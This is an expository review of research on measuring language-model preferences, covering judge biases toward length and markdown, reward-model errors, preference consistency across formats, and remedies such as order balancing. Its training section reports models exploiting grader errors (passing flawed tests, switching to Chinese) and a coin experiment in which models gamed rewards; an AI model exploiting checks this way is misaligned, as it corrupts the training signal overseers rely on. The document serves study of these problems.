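More recent judges differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. Soumik had judges compare 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long, and plain prose with the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other.

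| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the small negative scores could be due to chance. Most judges showed a larger preference for markdown, and better readability doesn't seem to explain it. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

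Norman and colleagues report almost no length preference in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is hard to reconcile with two other results on the same data. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons, and Norman's judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons that people hadn't called ties. Judges that agree with people this often would normally choose the longer answer more than half the time, which should produce a clearly positive correlation. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is weak evidence that length preference has disappeared.

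### Random and one-directional errors in training

Developers can use verdicts to train a *reward model*, which learns to give higher scores to answers that win comparisons. Another model then learns to write answers that score highly.

Suppose concise answers are better than padded ones in 70% of comparisons, but the judge is wrong 25% of the time. If the errors are random, concise answers win 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. The reward model can still learn that they are better, but it needs more data. It takes about 96 comparisons instead of 21 to put the result two standard errors from 50%.

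If all the errors favour padding, concise answers win only 45% of the time. The error rate is the same as with random errors, but the reward model now learns that padding is better, and more data makes this more certain. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the score gap in favour of concise answers shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41 with random errors and falls to −0.20 when all the errors favour padding.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for human raters, arguing that standard training doesn't remove directional error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how random error in training labels affects a reward model. The model scored 0.804 on one benchmark when 25% of the labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were.

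Adding judges removes only the errors they don't share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges' errors are correlated, so the number of judges overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

Reward models can favor either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. A DeBERTa-based model did so 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. For a Llama-based model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%.

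A grading error that always runs in one direction does the most harm when the model being trained can exploit it. The model can exploit a length bias by changing how long its answers are, but it can't control whether they come first, so position bias acts much like random error if the order is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, describes both situations. In one, programming tests passed some wrong answers, which inflated a model's training reward without changing its accuracy on new problems, and the error didn't grow over 800 training steps. In the other, a checker wrongly rejected answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

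## Whether answers that vary with format can show a preference

The results so far suggest a simple argument against reading any preference into a model's answers:

1. A preference puts outcomes in the same order however someone describes them and however someone asks about them.
2. Language models' answers change with the description and with the way of asking.
3. Therefore, the answers don't reveal preferences.

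The opening premise joins two conditions from research on human decisions. *Description invariance* means that a person makes the same choice whenever two descriptions refer to the same outcomes. Someone who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate should also accept it when the doctor quotes a 10% death rate. *Procedure invariance* means that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order. Someone who chooses memory over clearer instructions should also rate memory higher and give up more to get it. If $\succ_f$ is the order that results from one combination $f$ of description and procedure, the two conditions together require

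$$A \succ_f B \iff A \succ_g B \quad \text{for all } f, g$$

### People break the same rules

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so careless answers can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

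In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar failure, in which people's choices changed with how the options were described. They told two groups about a disease that would probably kill 600 people. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

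Few people would conclude from these reversals that humans have no preferences. Many psychologists think people construct many of their preferences when asked for them, using whatever the question makes prominent. But this can't apply equally to every comparison, because someone who reverses between the two bets would still prefer 16 dollars to four, whether asked to choose, price or rate them. A reversal is therefore evidence against a settled preference between those two bets, but not against the person's other preferences.

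The human results show that breaking invariance doesn't rule out preferences in a language model, but they give no reason to think that it has any. We already had good reasons to credit people with preferences before anyone ran these experiments, because people spend money and years on getting what they say they want.

### Comparisons that survive

If invariance can hold for some pairs and fail for others, we can keep the comparisons that come out the same way every time:

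$$A \succ^{*} B \iff A \succ_f B \ \text{ for every } f \text{ tested}$$

If none of the separate orders is circular, this one isn't either, but it may leave many pairs unranked. In the deployment example, it might rank memory above faster tools but not rank memory against clearer instructions.

Avoiding harmful tasks seems to be among the preferences that persist when the format changes. In the comparison of free text with JSON, every task that ranked above "Do nothing" in one format also ranked above it in the other, and the same was true of tasks ranked below it. This is enough to support a coarse preference, such as doing nothing over planning an attack, but not a ranking of the harmful tasks.

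Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, looked for a different kind of coarse ranking. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities included honesty, pride and self-understanding, and each pair appeared in both orders. Yazan also varied whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model itself or for another assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose.

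Across the four models, honesty won an average of 84.3% of its comparisons in the baseline version, and pride won 9.7%. Of 384 tested differences between the baseline and a changed version, 26 were statistically significant, and 16 of those came from giving the update to another assistant. In Gemma 4 31B, "satisfaction with what it is" won 8.1% of comparisons when the update was its own and 41.9% when it was another assistant's.

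The order is less stable than it appears from the 26 out of 384. Each win rate is based on only 31 pairs, so the test could easily have missed moderate changes. In Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped when the options swapped places. Yazan counts a flipped pair as a tie, which stops position bias from creating a false winner, and honesty can still score far above pride. But qualities with similar scores may have no order. Yazan also used a forced choice throughout, so the results can't show whether procedure invariance holds.

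Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, did change the procedure. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models about 72 entities to which a user might donate. The models compared them in pairs and also ranked 36 of them in a single reply. The two orders had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models. (When the researchers asked for alphabetical order instead, the models complied almost perfectly, and the result had nothing to do with the preference ranking.)

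In Hung's study, by contrast, forced choices and intensity ramps hardly agreed. So models violate procedure invariance for some pairs of procedures but not for others.

### Several orderings in one model

Answers that do change might still come from stable preferences. Suppose a model has three orderings of the deployment changes and uses each in a third of its replies:

| Ordering | Top | Middle | Bottom |
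|---|---|---|---|
| X | Memory | Clearer instructions | Ending conversations |
| Y | Clearer instructions | Ending conversations | Memory |
| Z | Ending conversations | Memory | Clearer instructions |

Memory beats clearer instructions, clearer instructions beat ending conversations, and ending conversations beats memory, each two-thirds of the time. The combined results form a cycle even though each individual ordering is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in the 18th century.

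Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models work somewhat like this. They showed seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets, using four wordings of the question and both orders of each pair. Depending on the set, they asked the models to choose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice in a dilemma about a runaway car.

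To test whether a single noisy ordering could explain the choices, they used a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, the condition requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

Nearly every combination of model and item set violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one option order at a time, so changes in wording or order can't fully explain them.

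A single ordering can break the condition if some options are noisier than others, so Chawla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices. The Thurstonian scores in *Utility Engineering* allow the noise to differ in this way. For example, suppose A, B and C have average values of 3, 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 10 for A and 0.5 for the others. Then A beats B 54% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time, which violates the condition.

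Unequal noise can't produce a true circle, in which each option beats the next more than half the time. In the study's example of a circle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This is better evidence against a single ordering, although 50 items form 19,600 groups of three, so a few circles among close choices could be due to chance.

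The researchers then fitted a mixture of orderings. In their model, a reply uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It is a coin toss with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise it follows Bradley–Terry scores $u_{ik}$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{u_{ik}}}{e^{u_{ik}}+e^{u_{jk}}} \right]$$

On the car dilemmas, a single ordering that protected children and pregnant women was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers. The older Gemma 3 12B's answers required about two orderings, and GPT-OSS's about four. Human answers to the same dilemmas also split, with an ordering much like Gemma 4's accounting for 59% of comparisons and one that protected doctors and executives accounting for 26%.

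The mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. For jokes, they were small or absent, although the fit found more than one ordering in five of the seven models. A high count of orderings is therefore weak evidence by itself. The highest counts are especially doubtful, because the method allowed at most five orderings and was less accurate with five than with four on simulated data.

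When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Conflicting rankings on a factual question aren't preferences, and Chawla and colleagues call them structured confusion. They treat conflicting moral orderings as different systems of value, but the fit alone isn't enough to distinguish different values from confusion. They acknowledge that their orderings have no independent validation.

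If the mixture account is right, a model whose answers vary may still have preference orderings. But each ranked list it gives would then come from only one of them, and we could speak of the model's preference only where the orderings agree.

### Characters and circumstances

The variation could also come from *personas*, the characters that a model plays. Companies train their models to answer as a particular assistant, but models also learn from text that contains many other characters, and a change of format might lead a model to answer as one of those instead.

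In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) report results that could fit this explanation. They adapted a psychological questionnaire in which people rate 42 statements about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. They had four models rate each statement in a separate conversation, and repeated the questionnaire 20 times per condition. Totals can range from 42 to 294, and neutral answers to every statement would total 168. The table shows the average totals with and without trivial formatting instructions.

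| Added instruction | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Put the reply in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | too few usable answers | 183 |

The code block raised Opus 4's total by 26 points, more than five times the standard deviation between its repeats. Anyone who had used only the plain version would have found the model's answers very repeatable and would not have known that they depended on the format.

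Tagliabue and Dung compare the effect to tuning a radio, where a small turn of the dial lands on a different but complete station. Within each format, the answers passed their test of internal coherence, which mainly required a standard deviation below two in at least four of the six themes. That test was lenient, since a model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would have passed. Three of the four models scored close to 168, the score for all-neutral answers, when given no added instructions, so neutral answers may explain much of their coherence. They can't explain all of it, because Sonnet 3.7 scored 253, an average of six on the seven-point scale, when an unrelated dialogue came before each statement.

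If personas do explain the changes, the question of what Claude Opus 4 wants is too vague, but there might still be a stable answer to what the assistant asks for under a particular company's standard instructions.

Some differences between answers can be explained without a hidden ordering or persona, because a preference can depend on circumstances. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether they endorsed a general principle and then gave them specific choices. They conclude that a minor change to a prompt can often reverse a choice. But some of their changes aren't minor. One raises the number of people a swerving car would hit from one to two, with five lives at stake if it doesn't swerve. Elsewhere, they ask whether people value looks over money in a partner, then tell the model that it is Peter and have it choose between two women, although a belief about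 people in general doesn't commit Peter to either woman.

This reply barely applies to the deployment example. A different number of victims is a good reason to change a moral choice, but a switch from paragraphs to a bare list is hardly a reason to want different working conditions.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If a model keeps to one ordering throughout a conversation, its choices within that conversation should be more consistent with each other than choices from separate ones. This may also happen without a fixed ordering, because models often try to stay consistent with their earlier answers, as Gu and colleagues note. If the format brings out a persona, specifying the persona in every version should shrink the effect of format. If circumstances matter, stating them in every version should shrink it.

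### A perfectly stable answer

Suppose a company trained a model to reply "Memory between conversations" to every question about its deployment. The answer would satisfy both kinds of invariance and be perfectly reliable, but it would show only what the company had trained the model to say.

Tagliabue and Dung apply the same reasoning to suffering. If developers have trained a model always to say that it suffers, or to deny it, its answer is not evidence of whether it suffers. This problem affected their own study, because most of the commercial models they tried refused the questionnaire up to 80–100% of the time. They attribute the refusals to training and used models that would answer.

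Such training can be hard to recognise from outside. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, argues that the model answers welfare questions as if it had learned in training how to answer them, though the commentary also says nobody knows exactly what happened.

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. A measurement with reliability $R$ can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{R}$ with what it is meant to measure. One run of one of Hung's instruments has a reliability coefficient of 0.051, so its limit is 0.23. The limit for the recited answer is 1, but the true correlation could be zero.

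A change of answer can even be evidence that a model isn't reciting a fixed answer, if new information caused the change. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this model put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, at 41%. The estimate fell to between 15% and 35% when the model had access to a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents. But the choice of documents can also bias an answer, and thezvi describes this selection as "stacking the deck".

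### Behaviour as a test

A real preference should affect more than the answers to questions about it, so researchers can check whether stated preferences predict what a model does. In another experiment, Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism.

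In the cost condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost two. In the reward condition, the favourite room paid two coins and the criticism room paid 20. The table shows the average number of letters read per session in each room, with the favourite room listed first.

| Model | Free exploration | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
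| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, the two newer models clearly favoured the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. When coins were offered, both Sonnet models went to the criticism room. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favourite room (3.6 versus 3.3), but with ten sessions per condition, that difference is too small to rule out chance.

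The tenfold difference in price was less of a deterrent than Tagliabue and Dung suggest. They note that it should have nearly eliminated visits to the favourite room, and take the visits that remained as a sign of strong preference. But the models received 200 coins, enough to enter the favourite room ten times, and one entry let them read all 20 letters there. The coins also had no stated use. Some models collected rewards by repeatedly entering and leaving the criticism room without reading anything, so the number of visits doesn't measure interest in the letters.

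The free exploration results are more informative, but the only alternatives to the model's favourite topics were coding, chores and insults. An extra room with interesting topics that the model hadn't named would show whether its stated interests predict anything more specific than a preference for conversation over work. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether they measured welfare.

Slama and colleagues tested more ordinary behaviour in conversations separate from those used to measure the models' preferences. When users asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When users asked how to divide 100,000 dollars, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The order of preference therefore carries over to another request, but recommending one of two entities is very close to preferring one.

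Refusals are a less direct test of preference, because the models weren't asked to express one by refusing. All five models refused donation advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Controversy could explain part of this, since a controversial organisation might get both a low rank and a refusal on grounds of neutrality. Three of the models did cite neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about their least preferred entities, compared with only 1% to 2% for their most preferred.

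The link nearly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. The researchers gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models scored slightly higher for entities they preferred, one tended to score lower for them, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Longer tasks with web searches and programming showed no effect, though that test was too small to detect a modest one.

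These preferences therefore predict the advice a model gives but hardly affect its effort. That may be what training for helpfulness should produce, just as a good accountant works equally hard for clients she dislikes. The preferences may instead be associations learned from training text that influence only closely related answers. Slama and colleagues consider both explanations, but their results don't show which is right.

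### What Anthropic does with the answers

These questions matter in practice at Anthropic, which promised in November 2025 to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about the development and use of future models. The company didn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models.

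An interview like this resembles the deployment request written in prose, and how much its format matters depends on what the company does with the answers. A company that publishes a transcript claims only that the model gave these answers to these questions. An easy improvement, such as a standard process, may be worth making even on weak evidence. But the company should keep a model running at its request only if the model makes the same request when asked in other ways.

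Anthropic also tests models' preferences before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on their safety testing, was the company's first to include a welfare assessment, which covered task preferences. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used pairwise choices among 3,600 artificial tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, a page from an online summary of that model's card. The best predictors of the choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. This again suggests a coarse order, in which helpful tasks rank above harmful ones.

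The same summary describes two checks on dependability in *Section 5*. The model's answers were harder to sway by nudging than those of earlier models, and its expressed preferences correlated with representations of emotion inside the model. The correlation is useful because it links the answers to evidence other than more answers. But resistance to nudging doesn't establish procedure invariance, because a model could hold its position under pressure from an interviewer and still give a different ranking in a bare list.

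Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews were among the most consistent of any model the company has evaluated. But the concern Opus 5 expressed most often was about the integrity of its own self-reports, and it often noted that it can't introspect reliably. Consistent ratings don't remove that concern, because a model with no reliable access to its own states could still describe them the same way each time.

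### A request that appears only in prose

Suppose the researcher in the deployment example runs the prose and bare-list requests 100 times each. Memory appears in more than 90 replies of each kind. A way to end abusive conversations appears in 80 prose replies but only five lists. These invented results support some claims and not others:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The model asks for memory in both formats | Yes |
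| The model usually asks for a way to end abusive conversations when it answers in prose | Yes |
| The model wants a way to end abusive conversations, however anyone asks | No |
| The model doesn't care about ending abusive conversations | No |

The last claim fails because a model answering an open request may leave out things it would choose if offered them. She could ask it directly whether it would rather have a way to end abusive conversations or no change. If it chose the change whichever option came first, and also rated it higher, the bare lists would have left out a preference that other methods detect. If its choice changed with the option order, the prose replies might mention the idea only because a few paragraphs take more material to fill than a list does.

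A model's behaviour could be stronger evidence of a preference than its answers. Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations. If the researcher's model had such a tool and used it when users were abusive but not when they were merely difficult, that would support the request in its prose replies without depending on the format of any answer. If it never used the tool, she would have a reason to doubt the 80 prose replies, however often she could reproduce them.

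## Ways to reduce dependence on wording and format

Combining many answers removes only the errors that differ from one answer to the next. If bare lists nearly always leave out a way to end abusive conversations, most of a thousand bare lists will leave it out too. The researcher in the deployment example therefore has to vary whatever she suspects is causing an error, such as the wording, the order of the options or the format.

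### Repeats and rewordings

Repeating a request averages out random sampling but not the effect of the wording, because every repeat uses the same words. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error in an average score. Without temperature and the terms for combinations of causes, it is

$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}$$

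for $N$ questions, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats of each combination. More repeats shrink only the last term.

Suppose the share of replies that put memory first varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If all 100 replies come from one wording, the estimated average share across wordings has a standard error of about 11 points, and more replies to that wording cannot bring it below 10. Spreading the 100 replies over ten wordings reduces it to about 6.

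Ignoring the effect of wording also makes results look more certain than they are. Messing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. He used one judge and one wording to compute 95% intervals for the average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained that average. More comparisons narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result for one judge and one wording.

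Averaging within one design can't remove errors that come from the choice of model or scoring method, so a researcher has to compare several designs or report how much the result depends on the choice. Messing advises treating the output format as a separate factor too, because a new format may change what the question measures. One of his prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit. If he had kept that prompt and marked those replies wrong, the prompts' share of the variance would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

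### Averaging over layouts

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared remedies for sensitivity to prompt layout on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The study used eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured the spread in accuracy across ten layouts. The table shows how many models had a significantly smaller spread with each remedy than with ordinary prompts containing two worked examples.

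| Remedy | Models with a smaller spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration: subtract the model's average leaning towards each answer | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Template averaging: average the answer probabilities over several layouts | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Further training on varied layouts | 1 of 8 | Higher |

Template averaging lowered accuracy because a single bad layout could pull down the average. A majority vote over layouts is less vulnerable to this, and it doesn't require token probabilities. On ten of the tasks, voting cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations. Some of that reduction is automatic, since a vote over several layouts varies less than the answer under one. Both models were already much less sensitive to layout than the small ones, although their spread still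 reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Batch calibration assumes that all answers should be about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other remedy. On yes-or-no questions about preferences, it would push the results towards half yes and half no, whatever the model preferred. The assumption is safe for forced choices that present every pair in both orders, because each option is then labelled A as often as B. But the method needs token probabilities, which developers can't get from GPT-6 Astra.

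### Balancing the order of options

With two options, asking in both orders balances the effect of position. Four options have 24 possible orders, so researchers often use only the rotations, which for ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option then appears once in each position, but B still comes straight after A in three of the four lists. Rotating ACBD instead would give different lists and possibly a different answer.

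Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured how much order dependence the rotations leave. They studied models that assign probabilities directly to the options, as Jev does. In two open-weight models on five data sets, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers based on a single list and 9.3% of answers averaged over rotations. Their own method, Runoff, brought this down to zero:

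1. Ask the model about each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, so that there is no order to affect the score.
2. Keep the options with the highest scores. There must be at least three, and together they must hold 99% of the probability.
3. Arrange these finalists by score, show the model every rotation of that arrangement, and average the results.

No step in Runoff uses the options' original order, so shuffling them can't change the result as long as the model answers identical requests identically. Two commercial models didn't always do so, and about 1% of their answers still changed. With 20 options, Runoff is also several times faster than averaging over rotations, because it compares only about four finalists. It was less accurate on a set of reasoning questions, by 1.5 points in one model and 3.1 in the other. The correct answer failed to reach the final more often on such questions.

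An answer that stays the same when the options are reordered can still be biased. When Huang and colleagues showed the finalists only once, with the highest-scoring one first, reshuffling the original options did not change the answers. But accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with the full method, probably because position always favoured the same finalist. Listing the options alphabetically every time would also keep the answers from changing without removing the position bias.

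Order mattered most when the model was unsure. When one model was given 20 options, shuffling them changed more than a third of its answers if the top option had less than 80% of the probability in the one-at-a-time scores, but only 7% if it had at least 99.9%. A changed answer is therefore often a sign that two options are close, which an average alone would not show.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether balancing the order of the answer options also brings answers closer to human judgments. Ten models read about a task, such as cleaning up a folder, and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Each model judged 48 scenarios in five formats: the original menu, the same menu in balanced order, a concise version, a version worded like a policy, and a free answer.

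How often a model chose to act depended on the format. Each model's largest shift from its result with the original menu ranged from 4.2 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 in GPT-OSS-20B. In eight of the ten models, the policy wording caused the largest shift, and balancing the order of the menu does not remove that effect.

Balancing brought all ten models closer to the votes of three human annotators. It gave the best fit of the five formats for every model except Claude Sonnet 5, for which the concise version fitted better. Gemini 3.6 Flash barely improved, and its agreement with the majority vote fell by 2.7 points. The annotators were computer-science students who all agreed on only 79 of the benchmark's 156 scenarios, so a closer fit to their votes is modest evidence that the answers were better.

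### Combining rankings of shuffled lists

*Permutation self-consistency*, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Found in the Middle*, applies the same idea to ranked lists. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the options and asks the model to rank them, using the same instruction each time. Software then looks for the *central ranking*, the one that puts the fewest pairs of options in a different order from the model's replies, counted across all the replies.

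The paper's example asks a model to rank three passages by relevance to the question "what are shrews?" Passage A mentions that cats hunt shrews, B describes what shrews are, and C explains how they find prey. The correct order is BCA. Shuffling the passages three times might produce the rankings BCA, CAB and BAC. The last two are wrong, and position bias could cause such mistakes. For each possible ranking, the table counts the pairs of passages ordered differently in these replies.

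| Possible ranking | Against BCA | Against CAB | Against BAC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| BAC | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| CBA | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ABC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| CAB | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| ACB | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

BCA has the lowest total. Two of the three replies were wrong, but in different ways, so the combined ranking is correct.

With 20 shuffles, the method improved every model on three sorting tasks. When GPT-4 sorted arithmetic expressions by value, the Kendall's tau between its order and the correct one rose from 0.84 to 0.90. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 0.35 to 0.53. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the benefit of 20. Varying the temperature didn't help.

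Tang and colleagues prove that the method finds the true ranking given enough shuffles, but the proof assumes that a true ranking exists and that shuffling makes the mistakes random. A model that favours options with longer descriptions will do so in every shuffle. A model may also have no single ranking. If its replies are split equally between the three conflicting orderings that produced Condorcet's cycle, all three tie for the fewest total disagreements. The software will still return one of them, so researchers should report ties and the number of disagreements along with the ranking.

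### Opposite wordings of a yes-or-no question

Some models tend to say yes, or to say no, whatever the question. Asking a question in two opposite ways and averaging the results can cancel this tendency. Suppose a model would judge an action wrong in 60% of replies, but a leaning towards "no" lowers every yes rate by 20 points. It then says yes to "Was it wrong?" 40% of the time and to "Was it acceptable?" 20% of the time. Counting a "no" to the second question as a judgement of "wrong" gives 80%, and the average of 40% and 80% is the correct 60%.

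This works only if the leaning lowers both yes rates equally, and it can't do that when one of them is already near zero:

| True share judging the action wrong | Yes to "Was it wrong?" | Yes to "Was it acceptable?" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 0% | 85% |

In the second row, the yes rate for "acceptable" would have to fall from 10% to −10% to remove the bias, but a rate can't go below zero, so part of the bias remains.

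Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that a model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" can also depend on the conversation. They asked models about 240 moral scenarios, each with two opposite wordings, and scored the leaning by adding the two yes rates and subtracting 100%. A consistent model would score zero. Without pressure from the user, all ten models in the main analysis scored within 6.6 points of zero. When the user disagreed with a model's first answer, the score often shifted towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test with only one of the two wordings would include half of that shift. Huang and Zhang therefore rely mainly on free replies that end with a stated verdict.

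A model may truthfully answer "no" to two preference questions that look like opposites. If it doesn't care about memory, for example, it could say that it doesn't want memory and that it doesn't want to be without it. Averaging the two answers would turn them into a 50% preference for memory, so researchers should report how often a model says "no" to both.

### Coding free answers afterwards

Researchers can let a model answer freely and have a separate coder sort its replies into categories. This preserves objections and reasons that a fixed format would exclude, but the coder can introduce errors. In Pochampally's free-answer format, two language models coded the replies independently and agreed on 85.3% of them. They could code 1,310 of the 1,440 replies. The other 130 all came from one model and resulted from technical failures, so they are little evidence of how clear the free answers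 were.

The choice of coder affected at least one result. One of the two coders belonged to the GPT-5.6 family. When only the other coder, from a different company, scored GPT-5.6 Terra's replies, the share of replies in which Terra chose to act rose from 57.9% to 67.5%. Similar checks for the other models changed the figure by at most 2.9 points. Researchers should therefore use coders from more than one company and have people check a sample.

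### What a stable result can hide

The main objection to averaging across formats is that the result can be reliable without describing any actual use. In the invented results for the deployment example, a way to end abusive conversations appeared in 80% of prose replies and 5% of bare lists. The average is 42.5%, which is far from the rate in either format. An average makes sense if it reflects a real mixture of requests, so a company whose customers nearly always ask in prose should give prose nearly all the weight. A claim that the model has a preference regardless of how it is asked requires similar results across formats, and an average can't show whether the results are similar.

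Even an average over many formats may not predict what a model does. All ten models in *DelegationBench* stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out the tasks with tools than they had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, but averaging more carefully over the judging formats would not have predicted it.

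Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different versions of a request, but this has worked poorly so far. Seleznyov and colleagues penalised a model for answering two layouts of the same question differently. Its accuracy was lower and varied more between layouts than when they simply trained on varied layouts. Huang and colleagues tested five open-weight models trained specifically to make decisions, and shuffling the options still changed between 12% and 31% of their answers.

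More effective training for consistency wouldn't necessarily give a model a preference, because it would reward any answer the model gave every time. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on political survey questions, each reworded 25 ways. They could make a Llama model agree with most Democrats or most Republicans almost every time by changing the answers in the training data, even when they tested it on the original wordings, which they had left out of training.

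Their results also suggest that training history can affect how firmly a model holds an opinion. Among Llama models that ended up closer to Republican answers, those that had leaned that way since the first stage of training changed 2% of their answers under one intervention, while those that had started out neutral changed 10%. The first group may simply have ended with stronger leanings, and the researchers didn't train specifically for consistency. Still, testing only final answers could miss such differences, so developers who train for consistency should test the model with wordings, formats and kinds of pressure that they kept out of the training.

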